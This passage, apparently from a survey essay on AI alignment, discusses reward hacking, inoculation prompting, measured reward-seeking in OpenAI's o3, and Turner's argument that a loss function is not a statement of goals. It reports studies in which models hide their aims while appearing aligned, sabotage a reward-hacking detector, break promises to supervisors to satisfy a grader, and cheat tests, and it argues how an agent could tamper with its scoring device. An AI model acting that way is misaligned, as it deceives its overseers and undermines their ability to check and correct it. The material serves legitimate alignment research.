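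A follow-up by Azarbal and colleagues used the same variable to improve behaviour. Their method, recontextualisation, first has a model answer under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The algorithm then pairs each answer with a more permissive prompt and reinforces the model on that pair. The model therefore practises behaving well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour. The researchers tested this with flawed training signals that would otherwise have encouraged models to special-case incorrect tests, lie to users, flatter them, or write for an evaluation metric at the expense of a good answer. Recontextualisation reduced all four behaviours without correcting the signals.

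Training a model on answers written for a different prompt teaches it to disregard part of the prompt it is given, which could make it worse at following legitimate instructions. The method also needs a model that already behaves better when asked to. If the prompt used to generate the answers has no effect, the answers are no better than before.

### How cheating spreads to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. One hack ends a program before any test can fail, so the scoring software records success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming environments vulnerable to these hacks, which they selected from Anthropic's production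 training.

The model learned to reward hack, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned reward. It cooperated with fictional malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. When they asked it about its goals, about half its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. In a test where it worked as a coding agent on a safety research tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

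Ordinary RLHF safety training only partly repaired this. Its prompts looked like chat, and afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was effective, and so was preventing the hacking.

The most informative remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, changed only the training prompt. The new prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, for example because it would help the developers understand their environments. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases and earned the same reward for it, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible reason is that cheating with permission, unlike secret cheating, does not resemble the conduct of a malicious person. The same reason may also explain Betley and colleagues' results with insecure code.

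The three experiments differ in which prompt the model answers and which prompt it trains on.

| Method | Prompt when the model answers | Prompt when it trains | What training reinforces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | Encourages cheating | Neutral | Honest solutions only | More cheating |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages misbehaviour | More tolerant | Answers that a flawed signal scores highly | Less misbehaviour |
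| Inoculation | Calls cheating acceptable | Calls cheating acceptable | Cheating | Cheating continues, but other misconduct is much rarer |

A designer who looked only at the scores would predict the first row wrongly and could not predict the other two. Scores still matter a great deal, because a faulty reward caused the hacking in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, and fixing it also removed the misconduct.

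It is less certain how often hacking spreads in this way. The Anthropic model had been given descriptions of the hacks beforehand, so it did not have to find them by chance during training. A team at AISI tried the experiment with competitive programming problems on open models, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models hacked consistently, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. That post's own experiment, which used only reinforcement learning, also produced hacking without severe misconduct. Inoculation is not a complete cure either, since Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

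### Learning to pursue the grader's approval

These experiments don't imply that a model will ignore reward. If training can give an agent the goal of running right, it might also give a more capable agent the goal of satisfying its grader.

Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what a grader will reward, and it is distinct from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses a few cases to separate the two. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward but did not seek it, because it had no concept of a grader. A model seeks reward without hacking if it considers writing fake solutions to pass a test but refrains because it expects the grader to notice. Its designers would approve of the behavior but not the reason for it.

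That case is hard to detect from behaviour, since a model that follows the developers' wishes would act the same way. A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions graders, but the model can also act on a belief without stating it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

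The researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, describing a world in which a grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. In one pairing, the first copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards single quotation marks in code while the company's leadership wants double ones. If the grader's preference has more influence, the first copy will use single quotes more often than the second.

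Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences solves a problem that appeared in early trials. A model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users wanted the same thing and follow it for their sake. The documents described only what each authority prefers, never how AI models respond, so the models could not simply imitate an example.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points during one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. The influence of the grader's preferences, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during the run. The balance between the other three authorities changed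 comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
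|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version's honesty depended largely on whether it believed the grader or the leadership favoured honesty. A similar difference appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. The 87% figure is close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion did not make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did make it far more honest.

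The researchers also tested the method on models with known aims. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership, and the method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. It failed for the user-pleasing model on three of four evaluations, where the grader appeared slightly more influential. The researchers attribute this to weak training of a model that had leaned towards the grader to begin with. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another version of gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. That version followed the grader much more than the original did, with the average difference on one coding preference rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the increase was only from 2 to 15.

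Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had been helping the model earn reward.

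These results show that one leading model became much more sensitive to the grader during reinforcement learning. Released models may not have the same tendency, since developers normally add safety training. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two. The method works only if a model recalls the documents during the task, and recall was low in some environments. The researchers examined several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results.

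The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. This was one person's project for a training course, on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it shows that training on automatic checks does not always make a model measurably more reward-seeking. The amount of training, the kind of tasks or the model's capability might explain the different results.

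### When varied training favours reward-seeking

The variety of training tasks may affect whether a network learns to reason about reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning should favor such reasoning over habits that earn reward without it. The argument depends on how widely each strategy applies. A habit such as checking for empty inputs helps with one kind of task, whereas working out what the grader will reward may help with all of them.

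Suppose, using invented numbers, that a useful habit starts out 100,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and that a whole training run adds 20 to the log-odds of any strategy that works on every task. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies gain 20 and the habit keeps its lead. If the same amount of training is split equally among ten kinds of task, each habit is useful for only a tenth of the training and gains 2, while reward-seeking still gains 20. Reward-seeking then ends up about 650 times as common as the habit. In the model of *Physics of RL*, greater variety can likewise make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

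The example assumes that reward-seeking learned on one task transfers fully to the others and that habits do not transfer at all, whereas real strategies transfer partially. Careful reading and honest effort also help on many kinds of task, so varied training should favour them too.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It breaks the change in how often a trait occurs during training into separate, measurable pressures, so that researchers can test arguments about misaligned traits that had mostly been qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework against several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

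The framework explains why traits spread, but it predicts that training will favour reward-seeking only if the model has some tendency towards it and that tendency earns more reward than the alternatives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the usual reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, but training could also favour similar motives that carry different risks.

The prediction is consistent with CoinRun, even though variety fixed the problem there, because variety removes only the goals that fail somewhere in training. Moving the coin makes the goal of running right fail, but the goal of satisfying the grader still succeeds wherever the grader's reward is the measure of success. An agent that correctly predicts the grader gets as much reward as one that shares the developers' intention when the grader rewards exactly what they intend, and more when the grader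 is wrong.

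## The argument that a loss function is not a statement of goals

If two agents can earn the same reward for different reasons, a designer with a correct loss function still does not know what a system trained on it will pursue. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who later worked on the experiment with perfect labels, went further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He argued that researchers should stop looking for a loss function that expresses human values. In his view, a loss function is a tool for shaping a network and does not have to describe the goals the network ends up with.

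### The plan Turner attacks

Turner took his target from a podcast interview with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who devised the example of the diamond in the vault. Christiano said that he mostly uses the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for a particular plan. Developers find an objective that captures what humans want, ideally exactly, and then build a system that has internalised this objective and pursues nothing else. Turner restates the plan in three steps:

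1. Capture what people want in a loss function to a very high degree.
2. Train the AI on that loss function.
3. Get the AI to care only about optimising it.

The loss function has to meet a standard that Turner calls robust grading, meaning that the objective stays correct however hard a capable agent optimises it. He accepts that this is difficult, and is 95% confident that any such objective will give high scores to some inputs for reasons unrelated to what its designers wanted. He concludes that designers should choose a plan that does not need a robust objective.

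The essay's criticism is narrower than its title suggests. Turner did not claim that this was Christiano's favourite plan, and Christiano had said in the interview that one generally cannot divide a system's alignment into outer and inner parts. After reading a draft, Christiano added that the reward need not be exact, as long as the agent cannot predict where it will diverge from people's own judgment in the situations the agent can reach. That is easier than grading every conceivable plan correctly, but it is still difficult when the agent knows more than its graders.

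### Wanting diamonds and wanting high grades

Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. It has to choose between plans, so it seems to need a way of grading them. Its developers might therefore build a grader, such as a simulation of a very intelligent person who estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train the AI to find the plan with the highest grade.

Suppose one plan would produce 1,000 diamonds and gets a grade of 1,000. Another would produce none, but its description confuses the simulated person grading it, who gives it a million. An agent that wants diamonds and understands both plans picks the first, while an agent that wants high grades and understands them equally well picks the second. The agent that wants diamonds also has no reason to look for confusing descriptions, so the grader's errors do little harm.

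Turner compares the grading plan to building an agent that cares only about toasters and then arranging the world so that it has to make diamonds to get toasters. In such a system, the agent works against the grader by looking for errors that the developers are trying to remove. He would rather train the agent to care about diamonds directly.

An agent that wants diamonds still needs some internal way to recognise them and predict what its plans will do, and this could have blind spots too. Turner conjectures that the risks are different, but he does not defend the conjecture there and says he does not yet know how more sophisticated values interact. There is good reason to think he is partly right, because an agent that wants real diamonds benefits from discovering errors in its own estimates, whereas an agent that wants high grades benefits from leaving the grader's errors in place. This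 does not help if the agent's idea of a diamond is itself wrong, for example because it includes cubic zirconia.

He also argues from past failures. Researchers have found no objective that would be safe for a powerful agent to maximise, whether the task is promoting human values, making diamonds, or copying one strawberry and then doing nothing. Because these tasks differ enormously in complexity, he thinks the difficulty lies in robust grading itself. Another possible explanation is that it is hard to get a powerful system to do anything specific by any method, and nobody had built a reliable diamond-maker without a robust grader either.

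### A tool that need not resemble its product

Turner instead compares the loss to a sculptor's chisel, which, he remarks, does not have to look like the statue. Each loss or reward changes the network's parameters, and the accumulated changes produce the behavior it ends up with.

A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not care about lifted paws, so a reward function that expressed the trainer's wishes would give no reward for them. The treats work because they make the dog more likely to attempt the next stage.

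A fitted line is an even simpler example. Fitting a straight line to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) by minimising the squared errors gives y = 2x. Minimising the absolute errors gives the same line, so the line does not show which method produced it. A line has no goals, but Quintin Pope, whose ideas influenced Turner's essay, makes a similar point about GPT-3. OpenAI trained the model only to predict text, yet a user can easily prompt it to select hard examples for its own future training, which would raise its prediction error.

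The chisel view changes which parts of training seem important. Under the plan Turner attacks, the loss must correctly score even a superintelligence's design for an advanced factory. Turner thinks that score probably does not matter, because an AI that could produce such a design could also set its own learning rate to zero to avoid being changed. On his view, developers should therefore concentrate on the early and middle stages of training, when they can still understand what the network does and its values are still forming.

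Under this argument, a correction that seems sensible may also be harmful. Turner imagines an AI that cares about people and has orders not to leave its laboratory without permission. Its trainers search for situations in which it would disobey, and find one where it believes somebody outside will die if it stops to ask. They penalise it for leaving, which might teach it to respect permission but might instead weaken the concern for people that made it leave.

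Turner applied the same reasoning to rewarding an AI whenever it makes someone smile, which is close to Hibbard's 2001 proposal. Yudkowsky's objection is very strong if the machine maximises smiles, but if the rewards only shape the machine, the outcome depends on what it was doing and thinking when it earned them, and it might come to care about the people who smiled. Turner said nobody knew whether this would happen, and he thought it premature to design complicated feedback schemes before researchers could predict the result of a simple one.

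### People and their brains' reward signals

The third step of the plan requires a system that cares only about its training objective. Turner considers this unnecessary, and he cites people as evidence that it is also unnatural.

Human brains contain circuits that respond to things such as sugar with a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it. If people had the kind of inner alignment that the plan requires, they would devote their lives to obtaining the signal or whatever triggers it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is pursuing neither. Turner infers that earlier rewards built up the soldier's loyalty and patriotism, and that he acts on those. In terms of outer and inner alignment, his loyalty counts as an inner alignment failure.

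Pope concludes that every human value arose through such failures. Researchers who try to eliminate these failures are therefore ruling out the only process known to have produced human values. He suggests studying which conditions produce which values, and then arranging for an AI to "fail" in a way that people would welcome.

Turner also describes a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found that using it was intensely pleasurable. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, and she developed an open sore on the finger that worked the controls. Turner uses the case to illustrate what happens when somebody does optimise the brain's reward, and why it is fortunate that most people don't. The case also counts slightly against his argument, since it suggests that a person with direct access to the reward signal can come to pursue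 it.

Turner treats the human example as only about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds, so someone who had thought the two approaches equally promising would move to 67% in favour of his. An opponent can object that an AI need not acquire values as people do, just as aeroplanes do not flap their wings, but Turner replies that the example still counts as evidence despite the differences. He also notes that the soldier's values and his reward signal may be less separate than the example suggests, because brains learn to find things rewarding through association. Playing a video game about a goose with his girlfriend left Turner fond of geese, and the soldier may likewise have come to find the thought of protecting his friends rewarding.

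Turner expects AI systems to acquire many values, as people do, and he thinks not all of them have to be good. An agent that cares about both people and paperclips will favour plans that serve both. He thinks having many values makes total failure easier to avoid but total success harder to achieve, because a system will also pick up values nobody intended. He admits that a system might care about people too little for it to matter, or might get rid of the concern on reflection, as a person might seek therapy for a fear of spiders. Cross and colleagues' result on wrongly weighted values would justify tolerating some bad values if people could accept every efficient compromise, but some efficient compromises between people and paperclips might leave people with almost nothing.

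### Four meanings of "loss"

Turner thinks that careless use of the word "loss" makes the original plan look more natural than it is. He separates four meanings.

| Meaning | Example of its use | Turner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The calculations that a computer carries out during training | The loss updated the network | Keep |
| The mathematical formula | The loss is a smooth function of the predicted probabilities | Keep |
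| A formula that represents a goal | This loss is aligned with the goal of writing good novels | Drop, and describe the thinking that training should produce |
| Something an agent cares about | The agent wants a low loss | Say exactly what it wants |

An agent that "wants a low loss" might want a small number in a certain part of a computer's memory, or it might want its predictions to come true. Only the first agent would get what it wants by overwriting the number.

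Turner tests the idea that a loss represents a goal by asking what someone should expect to observe if told that a loss function is perfectly aligned with writing good novels. He offers three possible answers. An agent may be able to get a low loss only by writing a good novel. The formula may reach its minimum, in some idealised version of the problem, only for text that people would rightly consider a good novel. Or training with this loss, in a particular set-up, may produce a model that writes good novels when asked.

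A loss function can be useful for training without accurately describing the goal, and an accurate description of the goal can be useless for training. Training on a large library with the ordinary next-token loss could produce a capable novelist, even though that loss never measures whether a new novel is any good. A perfect judge, on the other hand, might give a reward of 1 to every good novel and 0 to everything else. This reward describes the goal accurately because it gives no credit for anything less than a good novel. For the same reason, a model that never writes one would receive 0 every time and learn nothing, since a policy-gradient update is proportional to the reward.

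One reader accepted nearly all of this but wanted to keep "alignment" as a label for a large problem that nobody yet knows how to state clearly. Turner did not object to admitting confusion, but he worried that people who use the terms "outer" and "inner" are already assuming a particular way of dividing the problem.

### Whether a digit classifier's loss captures what people want

Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more* (2022) collects arguments about whether an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions. One argument is that contact with the world reliably corrects false beliefs and bad predictions, but nothing corrects wrong goals as reliably. A counterargument is that developers also train on data about people's preferences, which corrects wrong goals. A commenter on the post replied that this correction comes from the loss, and that "the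 loss function doesn't capture what you really want".

Turner said this seemed like a type error, a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another belongs. He asked for an example of a reward function that captured what somebody wanted. Another participant suggested noughts and crosses, with a reward of +1 if X wins, −1 if O wins and 0 otherwise. Turner accepted this for an abstract game but wanted an example from the real world.

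The participant then described a function that takes any 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image and returns the correct digit, or an X if the image is ambiguous or shows no digit. With 256 shades for each pixel, there are 2^73,728 such images. Nobody knows how to write this function down, but the participant said it captures what they want from a program that reads digits through a camera of that resolution. A set of correctly labelled images, and a loss based on it, would capture this imperfectly.

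Turner conceded that a loss function that accurately labels images of digits would provide exactly the right corrections during training, and that anyone who had it could use it as the classifier. But he denied that it represents a desire, which is a different kind of thing from a function that labels images. He added that a planner that tried to minimize the number in the computer's loss register would be extremely dangerous, however accurately the function labelled digits.

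He then returned to noughts and crosses, played on a real computer. By one of Hubinger's definitions, a reward is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, with perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. A model that seized control of the computer and recorded an endless series of wins would also be optimal, so the reward is not outer aligned. Yet training on this reward produces programs that play the game well, and nobody worries about it.

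Turner concluded that the idea of a reward that indicates what people want "just breaks down if you scrutinize it carefully". The other participant thought it was "not clear" why the concept would break down "when applied to more complicated environments", and suspected that Turner was asking for something else.

Turner's charge of a type error seems too strong. A contract has no desires, but it can correctly describe what a client wants, and the digit classifier's loss function can do the same. This works because every image has a right answer that doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, and because that answer is all anyone wants from the program. A request to run a company well meets neither condition. Whether a decision is good depends on its consequences, which whoever scores it has to find out. A correct score is still a meaningful concept there, but nobody can supply one for every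 case, and an agent may be able to influence the score.

The exchange also does not refute Turner's better argument, which is that correctly scoring everything a system did in training does not determine what the system learned. The reward in CoinRun was correct in every level, and the agent still learned to run to the right rather than to the coin.

Turner separately argues that no physical scoring device is safe to maximise. Suppose a device gives an agent 10 points a day for good work, or 10,000 over 1,000 days. If the agent instead spends the first ten days tampering with the device, it loses 100 points a day, but it can then set its own score to 1,000 a day for the remaining 990 days and finish with 989,000. The agent can offset a larger penalty by setting a higher score afterwards. The argument applies to agents that plan over long periods and care about the device's output. A researcher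 at the Alignment Research Center pointed out that it matters much less for imitation. A model that learns by copying recorded text gets no advantage in training from interfering with the computer that calculates its loss.

### Low loss as an approximation

Several researchers accepted Turner's account of how training works but saw less reason to abandon the older vocabulary. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares Turner's account to quantum mechanics, and the idea that training produces systems with a low loss to Newtonian mechanics. The quantum theory is more accurate but harder to use, and Shah thinks people can keep using the simpler theory as long as they remember that it sometimes fails. Turner agrees in some cases, such as chess, where he would reward the program for winning and not worry about what it learns from taking a queen.

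The Alignment Research Center's researcher gave two reasons for paying attention to the loss. Gradient descent tends to correct behaviour that gets a high loss, if it has enough time and the behaviour does not cause a disaster first. And policies that get a low loss in many different training environments will probably also do so in others. For example, one can predict what GPT-3 will write by asking what the best guess at the next token would be, given GPT-3's knowledge and reasoning ability. The researcher said that this works fairly well and wanted Turner to show that his approach predicts the behaviour of existing systems better or adds something useful.

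That is a reasonable demand. The low-loss approximation predicts behaviour well when training has tested that behaviour many times. It cannot distinguish between two rules that have the same loss in training but differ afterwards, as with the agents that seek coins or run right. Predictions in those cases have to be based on what is easy for the network to learn, and in 2022 Turner had no general theory of that either.

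*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a narrower version of Turner's point about reward. It claims that running a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. This claim is easier to accept than Turner's, and its author found it less interesting for that reason. As the title indicates, capabilities researchers do try to raise reward, even if the systems they develop do not.

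Wentworth had made a related argument in the discussion of *Will capabilities generalise more*. Whatever happens inside the network, people decide whether a system is good enough and what to change next. Their impressions are therefore also a feedback signal, which can mislead them because they often cannot tell where a problem occurred, even afterwards. Turner objected that feedback exists to shape an AI's thinking and does not have to be safe to maximise. Wentworth replied that if people use the reward only to steer a system's internals, his argument applies to whatever they use to judge the steering. After they talked in person, Turner agreed that nobody can solve alignment by watching whether an AI behaves well and adjusting the training until it does. Developers also need some theory to interpret what they see.

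### Hubinger's training stories

Hubinger had already conceded part of Turner's case. He wrote that "our biggest mistake" in defining outer and inner alignment was to assume that developers should first look for an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that optimises it.

He proposed that developers instead tell a training story, which has two parts. The training goal describes the internal workings of the model they hope to get. The training rationale explains why training will produce that model and not a different one. For a coding agent, the goal might be a model that fixes bugs because the user wants working software. The rationale would then have to explain why training would not produce a model that fixes bugs only because it expects an inspection.

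In the training stories framework, outer and inner alignment form one possible story among others. In this story, developers look for a loss such that a model optimising for it would be desirable, and then for a rationale for how training would lead to such a model. Turner likes the general framework but rejects this particular story.

In private correspondence, Hubinger also gave a looser definition, under which the training goal is a model with the same goal that the loss describes. Turner tested this definition with the example of an agent that finds gold coins in mazes. A trainer watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the agent seems to have reached the coin honestly. A clever agent could replace the glass with a screen showing a fake video. But an agent that really cared about gold coins would have no motive to do this, so if training produced such an agent,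 the trainer's grading would not need to be foolproof.

Turner wrote Hubinger's side of the dialogue, which Hubinger called a reasonable representation. In it, Hubinger agrees that the objective technically does not have to withstand such tricks, but he expects that in practice developers would need additional rewards to rule out an agent that also likes silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception during training. Turner objected much less to this position. Their remaining disagreement was about how good the grading has to be to produce the right agent.

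Another reader defended the older terms as a useful way to classify failures. A designer may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or rewarded the right behaviour and still got a system with the wrong motive. Turner accepted the distinction but preferred to say plainly that the designer rewarded a bad action, or that the training reinforced bad reasoning behind a good action.

### The same premise with a pessimistic conclusion

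In June 2022, six months before Turner's essay, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 16 to 19 deal with loss functions and start from much the same premise as Turner's essay.

Point 16 is that training hard on an exact loss does not create an AI that keeps pursuing that loss in new environments. Yudkowsky's evidence is that natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people do not explicitly pursue that aim. Point 17 is that nobody has a general method for putting particular properties inside a system, rather than in its visible behaviour, or for checking that they are there. Point 18 is that no scoring process can reliably tell whether an output is aligned, because some outputs deceive or replace the people scoring them. Point 19 is that nobody knows how to use losses and rewards to make a system care about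 particular things in the world, rather than only about its own sensory data and reward.

Turner thinks natural selection is a loose analogy for training an AI, and he prefers to compare training with what happens in one person's brain over a lifetime. Either comparison supports point 16, and Turner mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether that point is bad news. Yudkowsky takes it to mean that designers cannot choose what a system will want even if they find the perfect loss. Turner replies that they never needed the perfect loss. He agrees with much of point 17, since he says the bottleneck of the whole problem is learning to control how an AI generalises.

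Point 18 matters most if the system is trying to get a high score. If it isn't, a grader that could be fooled is a smaller problem, but mistaken rewards still reinforce whatever produced them. Turner's account of people partly answers point 19. A brain can reward only what its circuits detect, yet people come to care about their friends and their dogs. This shows that learning can produce values about the outside world, but it doesn't show how to produce a particular one, since no designer chose those friends and dogs in advance.

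Readers who reviewed Turner's essay on the forum LessWrong were similarly divided. One thought it among the best explanations of what was wrong with Yudkowsky's approach. Another accepted that robust grading is unnatural and that losses shape networks without directly setting their goals, but could not see why this made alignment easier. This reviewer argued that if the goal does not follow from the loss, designers have "even less control" over what they get. That objection is hard to answer without a way to predict which values a given training process will produce.

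Another reviewer thought it was easy to dismiss the search for better reward functions without offering a design for a safe AI. Turner pointed to another of his essays, which sketches how fairly simple training might lead to an AI that makes diamonds. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, summarised the sketch as training the AI around diamonds, shaping the rewards, and hoping that some concern for diamonds survives. He doubted it would work. Even if the AI came to care somewhat about diamonds, he expected that its mixture of values would be best satisfied by a universe full of something that is not quite diamond. He also thought that success would not teach anyone how to aim a powerful mind reliably.

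The reviewer's discussion with Turner produced a middle position that separates two kinds of situation. Some are so contrived that nobody would meet them without searching for them, such as a pattern of lights and clicks that makes the viewer enjoy kicking puppies. Others are missing from the training data but are bound to turn up, such as a diamond that the AI has hidden from its evaluators. The reviewer wanted the reward function to be right about the second kind, because errors there would gradually change what the AI valued. Turner was not convinced that even this was necessary, and asked which situations would really need a correct reward. Neither could settle the question by argument, because the answer depends on how sensitive a network's values are to occasional mistakes.

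### Some loss still has to be chosen

In *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Byrnes replied to a neuroscientist who doubted that AI would become a source of evil in its own right. Byrnes expected researchers to one day understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to copy them. A learning algorithm can serve almost any aim. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learns chess with one reward function, and with another it would learn suicide chess, in which the object is to lose. So Byrnes asked which loss functions would make a brain-like AI try to bring about a world of peace, justice and fun, and which would at least make it not try to exterminate humanity. He wrote that nobody knew the answer to either question.

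A commenter objected that specifying a correct loss function is the wrong way to think about alignment. They thought a system's architecture matters much more, and that probably no loss function would remain aligned under unlimited optimisation.

The commenter thought there was probably no such loss function, and Byrnes agreed that there might not be. He was also open to methods that don't involve losses. But he denied that choosing a loss is the same as writing down a utility function. If people have a utility function at all, it is full of learned ideas, such as the hope that one's children will have fulfilling lives. In his view, the brain's loss functions correspond roughly to inborn drives, and the genes have to specify them through circuits that cannot refer directly to anything so abstract. A simple loss can therefore help to produce complicated values.

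He replied that the importance of architecture depends on what the word means. Whether a network has 96 layers or 112 hardly affects how dangerous it is. If architecture means how a system is divided into parts, such as one that models the world and one that estimates future reward, it matters a great deal, but each part learns from its own loss.

The commenter then claimed that, for any reward function, it is possible to build an agent that earns a large reward and destroys the world. The commenter also claimed that some architectures would be useful with the right reward function but would never destroy the world, whatever the reward function. Byrnes accepted that a reward function alone does not determine what an agent will do. He thought the second claim was trivial if it covered weak systems. If it covered powerful ones, he thought it would amount to a complete solution to AI safety,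 and he wanted to see the details.

This exchange somewhat weakens the more sweeping versions of Turner's argument, but it does less to weaken his own position. Developers who stop looking for a loss that expresses human values still have to choose some loss, and they need reasons for their choice. Turner accepts that rewarding good actions and penalising bad ones is better than the reverse, other things being equal, but he thinks developers should justify the rewards by explaining how they will change the network. Byrnes takes a similar view, since he also wants to know how simple signals produce complicated values, and his own proposals start from human social instincts.

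### What later experiments add

In 2022, Turner wrote that he would become more pessimistic if, within about a year, his view had not led to an experimentally confirmed insight that people would otherwise have missed. The experiment with perfect labels, in which training on honest solutions led to more cheating, is a good candidate, though it came three years later. Turner wrote that thinking of reward as reinforcing earlier computations had let him predict and encourage this line of research. Some readers thought that plenty of other people would have guessed the result if told the set-up. A commenter replied that the hard part is usually thinking of the experiment, and that the view had helped with that.

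Recontextualisation and inoculation prompting improved behaviour without correcting a flawed reward, which is further evidence that a loss need not resemble the goal. Turner wrote that it would not matter what the loss looked like if developers knew how to produce the right kind of thinking. They do not yet know how, and until they do, an accurate reward is one of their most dependable tools.

The evidence of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 fits his argument less well. He had argued that agents would probably not end up mainly optimising their own reward, and he wrote that nobody had ever observed complete inner alignment. Later versions of o3 did not act only to satisfy their grader, but the grader influenced them more than it had influenced earlier versions. The chisel account does not rule this out, since rewards can strengthen reasoning about graders as easily as any other reasoning.

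One critic argued that Turner's claims hold for simple policy-gradient methods, but that a system that can model the world and plan will optimise reward once it is intelligent and knowledgeable enough, and that a language model has learned to imitate people who do this. A reply was that people can plan too, and many would refuse to leave their families for a machine that offered a lifetime of pleasant experiences. People can evidently know how to get a reward without wanting it, but this does not show a developer whether a particular model has learned to want reward or only how to get it.

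If reward-seeking becomes common, Turner's case against robust grading is much weaker in practice. Developers can tolerate a grader's blind spots as long as the system doesn't look for them. Once it does, the safety of its behaviour depends on how well the grader withstands the search, which is the situation Turner hoped to avoid.

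## Proposals for a better training signal

Every fault in the training signal matters more if a system looks for its grader's mistakes. Researchers have proposed several ways to improve the signal, and each of the five in the table changes a different part of it.

| Proposal | What the signal is computed from | Fault it addresses | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain reward | Rewards the designer might have meant, or a goal only the user knows | Literal pursuit of a faulty reward | The true reward is among those the system considers |
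| Adjustable reward | Measurements such as exam results, weighted by user feedback | A fixed proxy that omits something | Users notice problems while they can still correct them |
| Reward for internal states | What the system is thinking as well as what it does | Misconduct that nobody sees | Readings of the system's thoughts stay accurate |
| Written principles | Documents, answers and rankings based on a written text | Labels that record no reasons | The model applies the principles in new situations |
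| Structured elicitation | Objectives or values that people state and compare | Labels whose meaning is unclear | People can say what they value |

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass, but after deployment it encounters lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps as the one she wrote, so the robot cannot tell from her choice which one she meant.

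To put this in a formula, describe a path by its features φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and a reward by a weight for each feature. Alice writes the weights w̃ for her training environment M. The robot calculates φ̃, the average features it would collect there by following w̃, and infers the true weights w from

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible the weights were beforehand, and β is how skilled the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so weights don't become more probable just by rating all behaviour highly. On maps without lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight then affects neither the exponential nor Z, so the robot learns nothing about it.

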